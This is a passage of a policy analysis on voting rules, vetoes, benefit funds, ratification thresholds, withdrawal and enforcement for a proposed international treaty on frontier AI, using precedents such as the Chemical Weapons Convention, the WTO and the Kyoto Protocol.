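Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Companies would sign before they had such profits, when the promise costs them little. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to keep the promise if it were legally binding from the start, and OpenAI's decision to drop its profit cap supports this view.

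A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow if AI companies did, which is also when other countries might lose the most jobs and income. It would be less useful if AI did great damage without making much profit. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, and cites the GEF as a model. GEF donors negotiate new contributions every four years, so copying the GEF exactly would leave recipients dependent on the next round.

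An endowment would protect non-frontier states better. Frontier states would pay the full amount when the treaty took effect, and the fund would spend only the returns. At 4% a year, the $3 billion that Guterres asked for would yield $120 million, or about $1 million for each of the 118 countries that the UN advisory body counted as excluded. That might pay for a small team of safety testers in each country, but not for much computing power. To give each country $100 million a year, the endowment would need about $295 billion.

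A treaty could also make states' obligations depend on whether they receive the money they were promised. The Montreal Protocol does something like this by recognising that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the money and technology they receive. An AI treaty could suspend some of its reporting duties if the money didn't arrive. Suspending a ban on dangerous training would make much less sense, because every country would bear the risk, including those that were owed the money.

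If the frontier states controlled the fund, recipients would still depend on them for benefits. The Multilateral Fund's rule of separate majorities would fit well here because it would give non-frontier states a group veto over spending, even if the United States and China kept control of the training limits.

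## Protecting the outvoted side without a permanent veto

If non-frontier states could block spending from the fund and frontier states could block changes to the training limits, each group would have a veto over a different subject. When each group votes as a bloc, one can always block the other, so drafters can't remove that power altogether. But they can limit which decisions it covers and how long it lasts. They can also let a decision pass and reduce the damage to the states that lost the vote.

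### A different rule for each decision

The rules in the table are suggestions, based on precedents where there are any.

| Decision | Suggested rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings | The experts' text stands unless two thirds of states change it | Findings bind nobody, and a state that disagrees can say so in a note |
| Inspections | An inspection goes ahead unless a very large majority stops it | A suspicious state seldom has a majority behind it, and evidence can disappear during a debate |
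| Technical limits, such as a cap on training | Experts can tighten a limit at once. A majority of states then confirms it, and either group can delay the result once | Algorithms improve faster than councils usually decide |
| Budget | Two thirds, including most of the main payers. Last year's budget continues if the vote fails | Payers can withhold money anyway, but a deadlock shouldn't close the body |
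| Benefits, such as grants or computing time | Separate majorities of frontier and non-frontier states | Neither side would trust a fund that the other ran alone |
| Amendments to the treaty | Separate majorities, then ratification | An amendment could remove every other protection |

Under these rules, frontier states can block a larger budget and non-frontier states can block a bad deal on benefits, but neither group can shield its own members from inspection. States could still abuse a veto on one subject to win on another. For example, a large payer that objects to an inspection could block any budget until the inspectors leave, so last year's budget should continue until a new one is approved.

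*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) calls for an organisation of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that deals only with AI catastrophes. Its founding agreement wouldn't mention human rights or other values that divide its members. Governments could veto its basic ethical standards. Independent working groups would turn those standards into technical ones and could update them as the technology changed.

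The veto would protect any government that fears other countries' values, probably China as much as the United States. It would protect companies' and countries' material interests much less. A rule against reckless training is an ethical standard, but the number of operations that counts as reckless is a technical standard, and it determines which companies have to stop. Bayer wants the basic standards to be broad, so the working groups would make many of the decisions that matter, and most non-frontier states have few engineers to send to those groups.

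A government that disliked a number could also insist that setting it was an ethical question. The UN Security Council has had this problem since 1946. Its permanent members have no veto on procedural questions, but they have claimed one on whether a question *is* procedural. In 1948 the Soviet Union used this "double veto" to stop an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. A treaty with different rules for different subjects should therefore list the subjects and specify who decides doubtful cases, and nobody should be able to veto those decisions.

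### Thirty days of emergency powers

Both draft treaties on superintelligence let their director-general change certain rules for 30 days without the council's approval if waiting for it would create a security risk. These rules are the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research.

The drafts differ in what happens after 30 days. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can end the change. In the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the 15 council members have 24 hours to reach consensus. If they fail, a majority of those voting decides, so no single country can end the change.

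The emergency power mainly protects states that could be harmed by a dangerous model but can't test such models themselves, including most non-frontier states. The time limit protects frontier states, because a mistaken restriction should delay their companies by only a month.

The director-general could get around the time limit by issuing the same change again on day 31, which neither draft forbids. Repeating this every month would keep the change in force even though the council had refused to approve it. Under the 15-member draft, removing the director-general takes ten votes, so six members could block the removal and let this continue. The danger may be smaller under the US–China draft, because each country has a veto over the technical body. Either country might even be able to use that veto to cancel a change before the 30 days were up, which would greatly weaken the emergency power.

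Neither draft requires emergency changes to make the rules stricter, which is a bigger gap. A director-general could raise the training limit, perhaps to let members build a model for defense against a secret project elsewhere. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week for 10^22 operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25, ten times the drafts' limit, in a week. The council could restore the old limit on day 30, but the model would already exist. A mistaken restriction is much easier to undo, so emergency powers should only be able to tighten the rules.

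### A veto that only delays

A *delaying veto* lets the outvoted side postpone a decision, but not stop it if the majority votes for it again. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without the Lords' consent. The Commons has done so only a handful of times, partly because governments prefer to compromise. Intelsat's falling threshold similarly let Europe delay some decisions for 60 days.

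The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a single country delay a case only briefly. A government accused of breaking trade rules can refuse the first request for a panel to hear the case, but if the other side asks again, members must set up the panel at their next meeting unless they all agree not to. On 24 November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian exports, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil may now ask again. The refusal gave the United States a little more time to negotiate while Brazil remained under the duties.

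A delaying veto protects a minority from hasty decisions and gives it time to propose changes or win over a few votes, but it can't stop a majority that has made up its mind. Frontier states would therefore value it less than a permanent veto, and non-frontier states should find it easier to grant.

The main abuse of a right to delay is stalling a decision until it no longer matters. If each of the four frontier states in the council of 20 could demand its own 60-day delay, they could hold up a decision for 240 days by using their delays in turn. Companies may release several new models in that time. A treaty should allow each group one delay per proposal, and shouldn't treat a slightly reworded proposal as a new one. It also has to specify which rule applies during a delay.

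### Letting a decision stand unless states stop it

Drafters can let an action go ahead unless enough states vote against it, rather than requiring enough votes in favor, as is usual. The seabed agreement does this for mining plans.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* does this for *challenge inspections*, in which one member demands an inspection of a site in another. The steps are:

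1. A member sends its request and evidence to the OPCW's Executive Council and director-general.
2. The director-general checks that the request is complete and starts preparing.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention".
4. Otherwise the inspectors go, and the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive.

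Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41. The accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision. If both are on the council, only 39 members can vote, so any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it. Neither the 16 members who hold seats for their chemical industries nor the other 25 have enough votes to stop an inspection on their own.

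The same fraction would work badly in the council of 20. Three quarters is 15 votes, so the 16 non-frontier states could stop any inspection that the frontier states wanted. The threshold would have to be at least 17 votes to prevent either group from stopping an inspection alone. In general, the threshold has to be higher than the larger group's share of the seats.

Reversed voting protects the accuser, which may be a small state with few allies, but it exposes the accused to harassment, since a rival could demand inspections just to learn secrets. To limit this risk, the convention lets the inspected state protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons and propose other ways to prove its innocence. If the council finds that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

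The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members have asked for improvised missions instead, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the OPCW with handling many lesser failures well through informal questions, technical help and specific targets.

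Governments have not requested challenge inspections even when they had serious suspicions. A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection. Governments may avoid the procedure because they must accuse another state publicly and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by choosing some inspection sites at random, so that no state has to accuse another.

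Members can also obstruct inspectors without voting. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members hadn't told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 hadn't told it which radio frequencies they could use.

Under the trade system before the WTO, a ruling needed every country's consent, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995, WTO members have been able to reject a ruling only by consensus. They have 60 days to adopt a panel's report, unless one of the parties appeals. After an appeal, they have 30 days to reject the appeal body's ruling, and if they don't, the parties must accept it unconditionally. This protects a small country that wins a case against a large one.

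However, the members reversed the consensus rule only for adopting rulings. Appointing a judge to the seven-member Appellate Body still takes consensus. The United States blocked appointments as terms expired, and on 11 December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to decide a case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. A losing country can now block a ruling by appealing it, because the body can't hear the appeal and members can't adopt the ruling until the appeal is over.

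At the meeting where Brazil asked for a panel, Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, filling the empty seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. The group had proposed this 101 times before, and the United States again refused. It argues that the judges created obligations that members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration. As *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains, their appeals in disputes with other members go "into the void". By the end of 2022, there had been too few cases to judge how well the arbitration works.

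The United States had lost its veto over rulings but could still block appointments. An AI treaty that reversed the vote on inspections would have the same weakness if one state could keep the post of chief inspector empty. One remedy is to let officials stay until members agree on a successor. The treaty would have to say so explicitly, because one American complaint was that former judges had kept deciding cases.

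### Experts write, governments amend

Reversed voting also suits scientific reports, where governments might delete findings they dislike. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested such a rule for the UN's AI panel while governments were still negotiating its design. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write an annual report. A council of 40 states, including the leading AI countries, would review it. Changing any of the experts' text would take two thirds of the council, or 27 votes. Any state on the council could add a footnote saying it disagreed.

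The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relies on consensus. Morse and colleagues think consensus would be too slow for AI, where a report may be out of date within a year.

The rule protects the experts from a few determined governments, and the footnotes let governments avoid appearing to accept findings they dispute. But if the United States objected to a passage about loss of control over AI, newspapers might quote the footnote more than the passage.

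The proposal has a more serious gap, because the council would also have to approve the finished report by a two-thirds majority. Fourteen states could block the whole report until the experts made changes that those states couldn't make themselves. The council would also approve the list of experts, so governments could influence the text before anyone wrote it. It would help if the report took effect unless two thirds of the council rejected it, and if the list of experts needed only a simple majority.

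Under Morse and colleagues' proposal, smaller working groups would also publish drafts of their own reports twice a year, before the council could review them, so the findings would still be public if the annual report were blocked.

The panel's members all serve as individuals, and the General Assembly didn't create a council of states within it. This removes the risk that governments will rewrite the report, but it also gives them less reason to feel bound by it.

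### Opt-outs and compensation

An outvoted state can also let a decision pass and opt out of it. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which have 197 parties, an amendment binds every party that doesn't reject it in time. Since 2024, parties have had ten months to reject new amendments, down from 18.

Eleven countries rejected the amendments that members adopted in 2024. Seven of them, including Germany and Canada, said they needed their parliaments' approval first. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy appear to have had political objections. The amendments still took effect for most of the other parties in September 2025. They include a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It is unclear what declaring one would mean for the countries that haven't accepted it.

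Opt-outs protect any outvoted state and let the majority go further than consensus would allow. They work well when participating states still benefit without the others. For example, Barbados could opt out of an expensive data-centre reporting format, and the format would still be useful elsewhere.

Opt-outs work badly for limits on AI training. If the United States opted out, the limit would bind nearly every country except the one whose companies are most likely to exceed it, and the risk would still cross borders. An opt-out from a safety limit therefore gives a frontier state something close to a veto, but is worth almost nothing to a state without frontier companies. Drafters should allow opt-outs for paperwork and perhaps for standards on ordinary AI products, but not for rules against catastrophic risks. States that need more time can be given a later deadline, as the Montreal Protocol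 did by allowing developing countries ten extra years.

A compensation rule requires the majority to cover the losses its decisions impose on the minority. In an earlier example, each of the sixteen non-frontier states gained one unit from a decision, and each of the four frontier states lost five. Under this rule, the majority would owe 20 units for a gain of 16, so it would probably drop the proposal. If each frontier state lost only three units, the majority could pay the 12 and still be four units better off. The rule discourages decisions that do more harm than good, but it gives no state a veto.

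Real losses are harder to measure, and the states that suffer them have an incentive to exaggerate them and may even create some. Under the UN's carbon-credit schemes, some chemical plants appear to have produced more of a powerful greenhouse gas because destroying it earned them credits. A country that expected payment for idle data centres might build more of them, so a treaty should count only projects that existed before anyone proposed the rule.

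It is also hard to imagine Bangladesh compensating the United States for a rule that stops American companies from training a dangerous model. Compensation is more plausible for bystanders, such as a developing country that had just paid for a data centre it could no longer use, or the Netherlands if it lost sales of chip-making machines. Frontier states would have to supply much of the money, so compensation mostly protects non-frontier states.

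### Lowering a training limit

Suppose the council of 20 enforces the limit of 10^24 operations from the two drafts. Researchers then publish a method that reaches the same capability with a third of the computing power. On day 0 the director-general uses the emergency power to lower the limit to 3.3 × 10^23, which restores the old ceiling on capability. The sixteen non-frontier states support this. The four frontier states oppose it because it would stop several of their companies' commercial projects.

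On day 30 the council votes 16 to 4. The table shows what happens next if the director-general can't repeat the emergency change. The delaying veto postpones the result for 60 days, and the second vote, like the first, needs 11 votes to pass.

| Rule | Limit from day 30 | Limit from day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four frontier states must agree | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Simple majority of 11 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
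| Delaying veto, emergency limit lapses | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 if 11 states still support it |
| Delaying veto, emergency limit continues | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 if 11 states still support it |

If the frontier states have a veto, the non-frontier states are protected for only 30 days, even if the experts were right about the danger. Under a simple majority, the frontier states are outvoted on day 30, and the other members have no reason to listen to them afterwards.

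The effect of a delaying veto depends on which limit applies during the delay. According to figures from Scher and colleagues, 1,600 H100 chips can complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a week. If the old limit returned for 60 days, one company with that many chips could finish eight such runs before the second vote. The models would already exist by the time the frontier states formally lost on day 90.

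If the emergency limit continued, the frontier states would have 60 days to persuade six of the sixteen others, which would leave ten votes in favor. They could present evidence that the new method is less dangerous than it looked, or suggest an exemption for medical models. They could also offer computing time to a few governments that need it. This is less admirable, but it is possible under any voting rule. If fewer than six changed their minds, the lower limit would become permanent.

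Frontier states would dislike the continuing limit, since their companies would lose at least three months and might win nothing. A compromise could apply the limit only to new training runs and let companies finish those that inspectors had already approved. Companies would then rush to get runs approved whenever they expected a lower limit, so the exemption should cover only approved runs that had started before day 0.

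## Joining, leaving and enforcing

In that example the frontier states stay in the council after losing the vote. A real state could refuse to join, stop paying, ignore the decision or leave. If the body can't work without that state, any of these has the same effect as a veto. Drafters can therefore remove a single-state veto from the voting rule and still leave one elsewhere in the treaty.

### Treaties that wait for particular states

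A treaty is not binding until it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by particular states.

In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at a disarmament conference in Geneva that worked by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to three. But the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The list covers states that took part in the Geneva conference and had nuclear power or research reactors, including India, which has never signed.

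Each of the 44 can therefore prevent the treaty from entering into force. Nearly 180 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 are not among them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's tests, but it can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

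The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set a percentage instead of listing the countries that had to ratify it. To enter into force, it needed 55 ratifications, including those of industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Australia 2.1%.

| Who stays out | Share of emissions left | Enough for 55%? |
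|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. At first, no country's share was large enough to give it a veto. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining countries exceeded the threshold by only 8.9 percentage points. Russia's share was larger than that, so it gained a veto. Australia's refusal in 2002 would have given Japan a veto too, but Japan had just ratified.

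Russia used its position to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia settled for modest concessions, partly because its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy and it could easily meet its target.

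### A computing-power clause for AI

An AI treaty that copied this clause would take effect once its members had 55% of the world's AI computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the large AI clusters it could identify and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. The split is rough because the estimate covers only a minority of the world's AI chips and Chinese clusters are probably harder to find.

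| Share needed | Can the United States block? | Can China block? | Smallest group that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | No | The United States alone |
| 55% | Yes | No | The United States alone |
| 80% | Yes | No | The United States and half of the rest |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | The United States and China |

At 55%, the clause would give the United States a veto, which it didn't have over Kyoto. Even a large error in the estimate of the US share wouldn't change this, because the country would keep its veto unless its true share were 45% or less. Drafters could remove the veto only by lowering the threshold to 25% or less, and at 25% every other country with AI clusters, including China, would have to join. The United States and China could together block entry into force at any threshold above 10%.

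If drafters require only a set number of ratifications, the treaty may take effect without the states it most needs to bind. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 2021 after 50 ratifications, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined. WAICO requires only three ratifications. The Seabed Authority has worked without the United States for three decades.

A treaty that can take effect without a powerful state can put pressure on that state to join, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the United States. The convention was due to take effect 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it, and the 65th did so in October 1996. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had no seat on the first Executive Council and no inspectors on the staff. Members would also have restricted trade in certain chemicals with it, and the American chemical industry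 warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect.

The pressure on the United States to join the Chemical Weapons Convention worked because American companies wanted to trade with members and the government had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. An AI treaty would have to put countries that stay out at an equal disadvantage.

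A treaty could also start in stages. Incident reporting and shared safety testing could begin after, say, 40 ratifications. Training limits could begin once the United States and China had both joined, since neither is likely to limit its training alone. Either country could still block the limits by staying out, but it couldn't block the reporting and testing.

### Refusing to pay and leaving

A member state can still threaten to leave. The United States paid 22% of the WHO's compulsory contributions until it left in January 2026, and the WHO cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth. To replace a member that pays 22%, the others must each pay 28% more. If no member paid over 10%, losing one would raise the others' bills by at most 11%. A cap on contributions therefore weakens the threat, but poorer members pay more from the start.

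Exit clauses matter more where a treaty restrains dangerous activities. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

A state that wanted to exceed a treaty's limit on AI training could prepare during the notice period for withdrawal and start the day after it ended. A longer period, perhaps a year with inspections throughout, would give other states more time to react. The treaty could also require a departing state to return any chips it had received as a member, or to keep them under inspection. This would restrain a country that imports its chips but would do little to restrain the United States, whose companies design them.

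### Enforcement through the Security Council

As Wasil and colleagues explain, the IAEA can't punish a member state that breaks the rules by diverting nuclear material. Its board can only report the case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action. Any permanent member of the Council can veto these measures, although no state can veto the report itself.

After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, the UN Security Council unanimously required Syria to give up its chemical weapons and threatened measures if it failed to comply. In 2015 the Council created a joint team of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was behind further attacks. The team blamed the Syrian government for several of them.

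In February 2017 a resolution to impose sanctions won nine votes, just enough to pass, but Russia and China vetoed it. In October and November Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the team's mandate. Twelve of the 15 members voted for the last one.

OPCW members responded in their own conference, where no state has a veto and decisions pass with two thirds of the votes cast. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia opposed both decisions but couldn't block them. However, the conference had no power to order sanctions.

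An AI body that relied on the Security Council would have the same problem, and both frontier states are permanent members. If the council of 20 decided by 16 votes to four that an American company had broken the training limit, the United States could still veto any sanctions. It could also protect an ally, as Russia protected Syria. Brazil and Barbados would have no such protection, so UN sanctions would threaten almost only non-frontier states.

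The UN Security Council has once designed a procedure so that a veto would help enforcement rather than block it. Under its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal, a participant in the deal could complain of serious non-compliance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September.

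Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, so even this clause didn't secure their cooperation. All five permanent members had accepted the clause in advance, for use against a country that wasn't one of them. The United States and China are unlikely to accept one that applies to their own laboratories. An AI body would do better to rely on penalties that its members can apply themselves, such as suspending a violator's votes, chip supplies or access to their markets.

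### The biological weapons protocol

A state can also block the creation of any enforcement mechanism. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it. Wasil and colleagues note that the programme came to light only through defectors.

In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to them, and investigations of suspected violations. By 2001 the chair had a draft of about 200 pages. That July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government couldn't support the draft even with changes, and the talks collapsed. Mahley argued that the inspections would put national security and confidential business information at risk without catching cheats.

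The objection about cheats had some merit, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous organism in equipment with many innocent uses and then clean up quickly. Several other governments also had doubts and could let the United States take the blame. The talks worked by consensus, but the remaining states could have tried taking the text to the General Assembly, as Australia did with the test ban. They didn't, probably because a protocol that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been worth little.

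The American arguments would apply almost unchanged to inspections of AI laboratories, where the trade secrets are worth more. The convention still has no inspectors, which shows that a refusal to accept verification can last for decades. Before asking a frontier state to ratify an AI treaty, its supporters will therefore need inspection methods that reveal as little as possible.

### What the frontier states can get without a treaty

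A state's threat to stay out of an agreement is more credible the better its alternatives are. US official documents show a clear preference for deals with chosen partners over a global body. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, supports work among like-minded countries but says that many efforts at the UN and elsewhere promote "burdensome regulations" or serve Chinese interests. In January 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN's climate convention.

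At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump repeated that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). He also called for great care with the technology's bad elements.

Meanwhile, at a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange was due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the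 summit produced no formal AI agreement.

In Shenzhen, Trump and President Xi Jinping went a little further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should use AI to launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

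These results are modest, and most of the competition continues. But an incident channel addresses misunderstandings between the superpowers, one of the risks that each can least control alone, and it needed no votes from anyone else. The two can negotiate a limit on training in the same way if they later want one. Non-frontier states would benefit from a safer relationship between the superpowers but would have no part in setting its terms.

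China has a different outside option. Besides talking to Washington, it can work through the UN, where it has many supporters, or through WAICO. It can therefore support international oversight in general without committing itself to any particular inspection.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that tried to reach frontier AI development through companies and produced the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list was still open, and the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

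Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Under the declaration, signatories would develop common methods for testing frontier models, publish results that aren't sensitive, and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also promise to support outside testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no deadlines or common limit on risk.

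Voluntary commitments have the advantage that companies can make them even if their government refuses to join. OpenAI can promise to let outsiders test its models whether or not the White House likes international agreements. But a company can break a voluntary promise, and the declaration makes "competent national authorities" responsible for overseeing safety standards. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important of those authorities is the US government, which didn't sign.

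### What non-frontier states can withhold

Frontier and non-frontier states can each put pressure on the other by refusing to cooperate. Every step in a supply chain is necessary, so a country that controls a step nobody else can perform has something like a veto. No country could add factories for the most advanced chips without new machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have similar power over other steps.

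So far, non-frontier states have mostly used their leverage over the chip supply chain on behalf of one frontier state against the other. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019. It would have trouble doing the same to the United States, because ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so Washington could also stop production. Chips already in American data centres would also keep running.

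A smaller dispute with China shows how quickly the target of pressure can retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China stopped exports from the company's Chinese factories, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

Minerals offer less leverage than the speeches at the UN suggested. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. It halted exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and Chinese companies own many of the mines. The best example of mineral leverage comes from China, a frontier state. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to US tariffs, and at the September 2026 summit the White House was still trying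 to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*.

Countries with cheap energy can refuse to host data centres or attach safety conditions to permits. This works only if the developer cannot build elsewhere, and the Gulf states, the Nordic countries and Canada are competing for the same projects.

Market access may be the strongest tool, because countries that buy AI can use it without owning any part of the supply chain. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with these duties, but Meta refused.

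A coalition of the EU, Japan, Britain, India, Canada, Brazil and South Korea would have about a third of world GDP, more than the United States, and a developer would be very reluctant to lose all of these customers. But each government would prefer that the others faced retaliatory American tariffs while its own citizens kept their access. The coalition therefore needs its members to commit before anyone threatens them one at a time.

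### Agreements among middle powers

The term "middle powers" often refers to countries with considerable wealth, technology or diplomatic weight, but much less than the United States or China. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together. Their main proposals for AI differ in how they would influence the frontier states.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition whose members would give up dangerous AI research and open their facilities to monitoring. They would pressure other countries to join by restricting trade with those that refused, and the restrictions would hurt more as the coalition grew. Eventually the United States and China would find themselves better off joining than staying out.

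The plan resembles the trade rules that helped bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it requires far more. The United States had little use for chemical weapons by 1997, whereas its government now regards leadership in AI as vital. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe also depend on American military protection, so they might well refuse to impose heavy sanctions on the United States, at least until they became much more afraid of AI.

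*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead proposes that middle powers pool money, computing power and researchers to build their own advanced AI. With a good alternative, they would be harder to threaten with the loss of American or Chinese models. The project wouldn't directly bind either superpower, and it could add another competitor at the frontier, which the plan for a coalition against superintelligence is meant to prevent.

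Governments have been more cautious. The call that Finland and Norway launched in September and the Paris Call both rely on persuasion and the companies' consent. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 works by consensus and includes both superpowers, so either could block the standards. Britain would have more to bargain with if the middle powers had already agreed to require the same safety tests for access to their markets. This would apply the idea behind Trager and colleagues' certification plan without waiting for the United States.

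### One central body or several

If states are going to bargain in so many places, it may be a mistake to look for one body that balances them all. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) argues that efforts to centralise AI governance are premature because the technology changes too fast and affects too many areas for any one institution to handle. Several overlapping bodies can try different approaches, and if one fails, others can carry on.

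Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model. It has no central government, and separate organisations manage its technical standards and addresses with limited state involvement. The authors accept that AI raises much broader questions of public policy and so needs more government involvement. They expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, and narrower agreements in bodies that include everyone.

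The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues for a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Climate change already has one, with a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds and many smaller groups. In AI, different bodies could assess the science, set standards, share benefits and deal with security, each with the members it needed.

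With separate bodies, states can use a different voting rule for each subject, and a deadlock in one body needn't stop work in the others. States can also leave the United States and China to negotiate military limits between themselves. Kerry and colleagues point out that no broad agreement on military AI is possible until those two agree.

The argument for overlapping AI bodies is weaker for a limit on dangerous training. Another testing network can take over the work of one that closes, but United States membership in ten AI bodies does not protect anyone from dangerous training if none of those bodies limits it.

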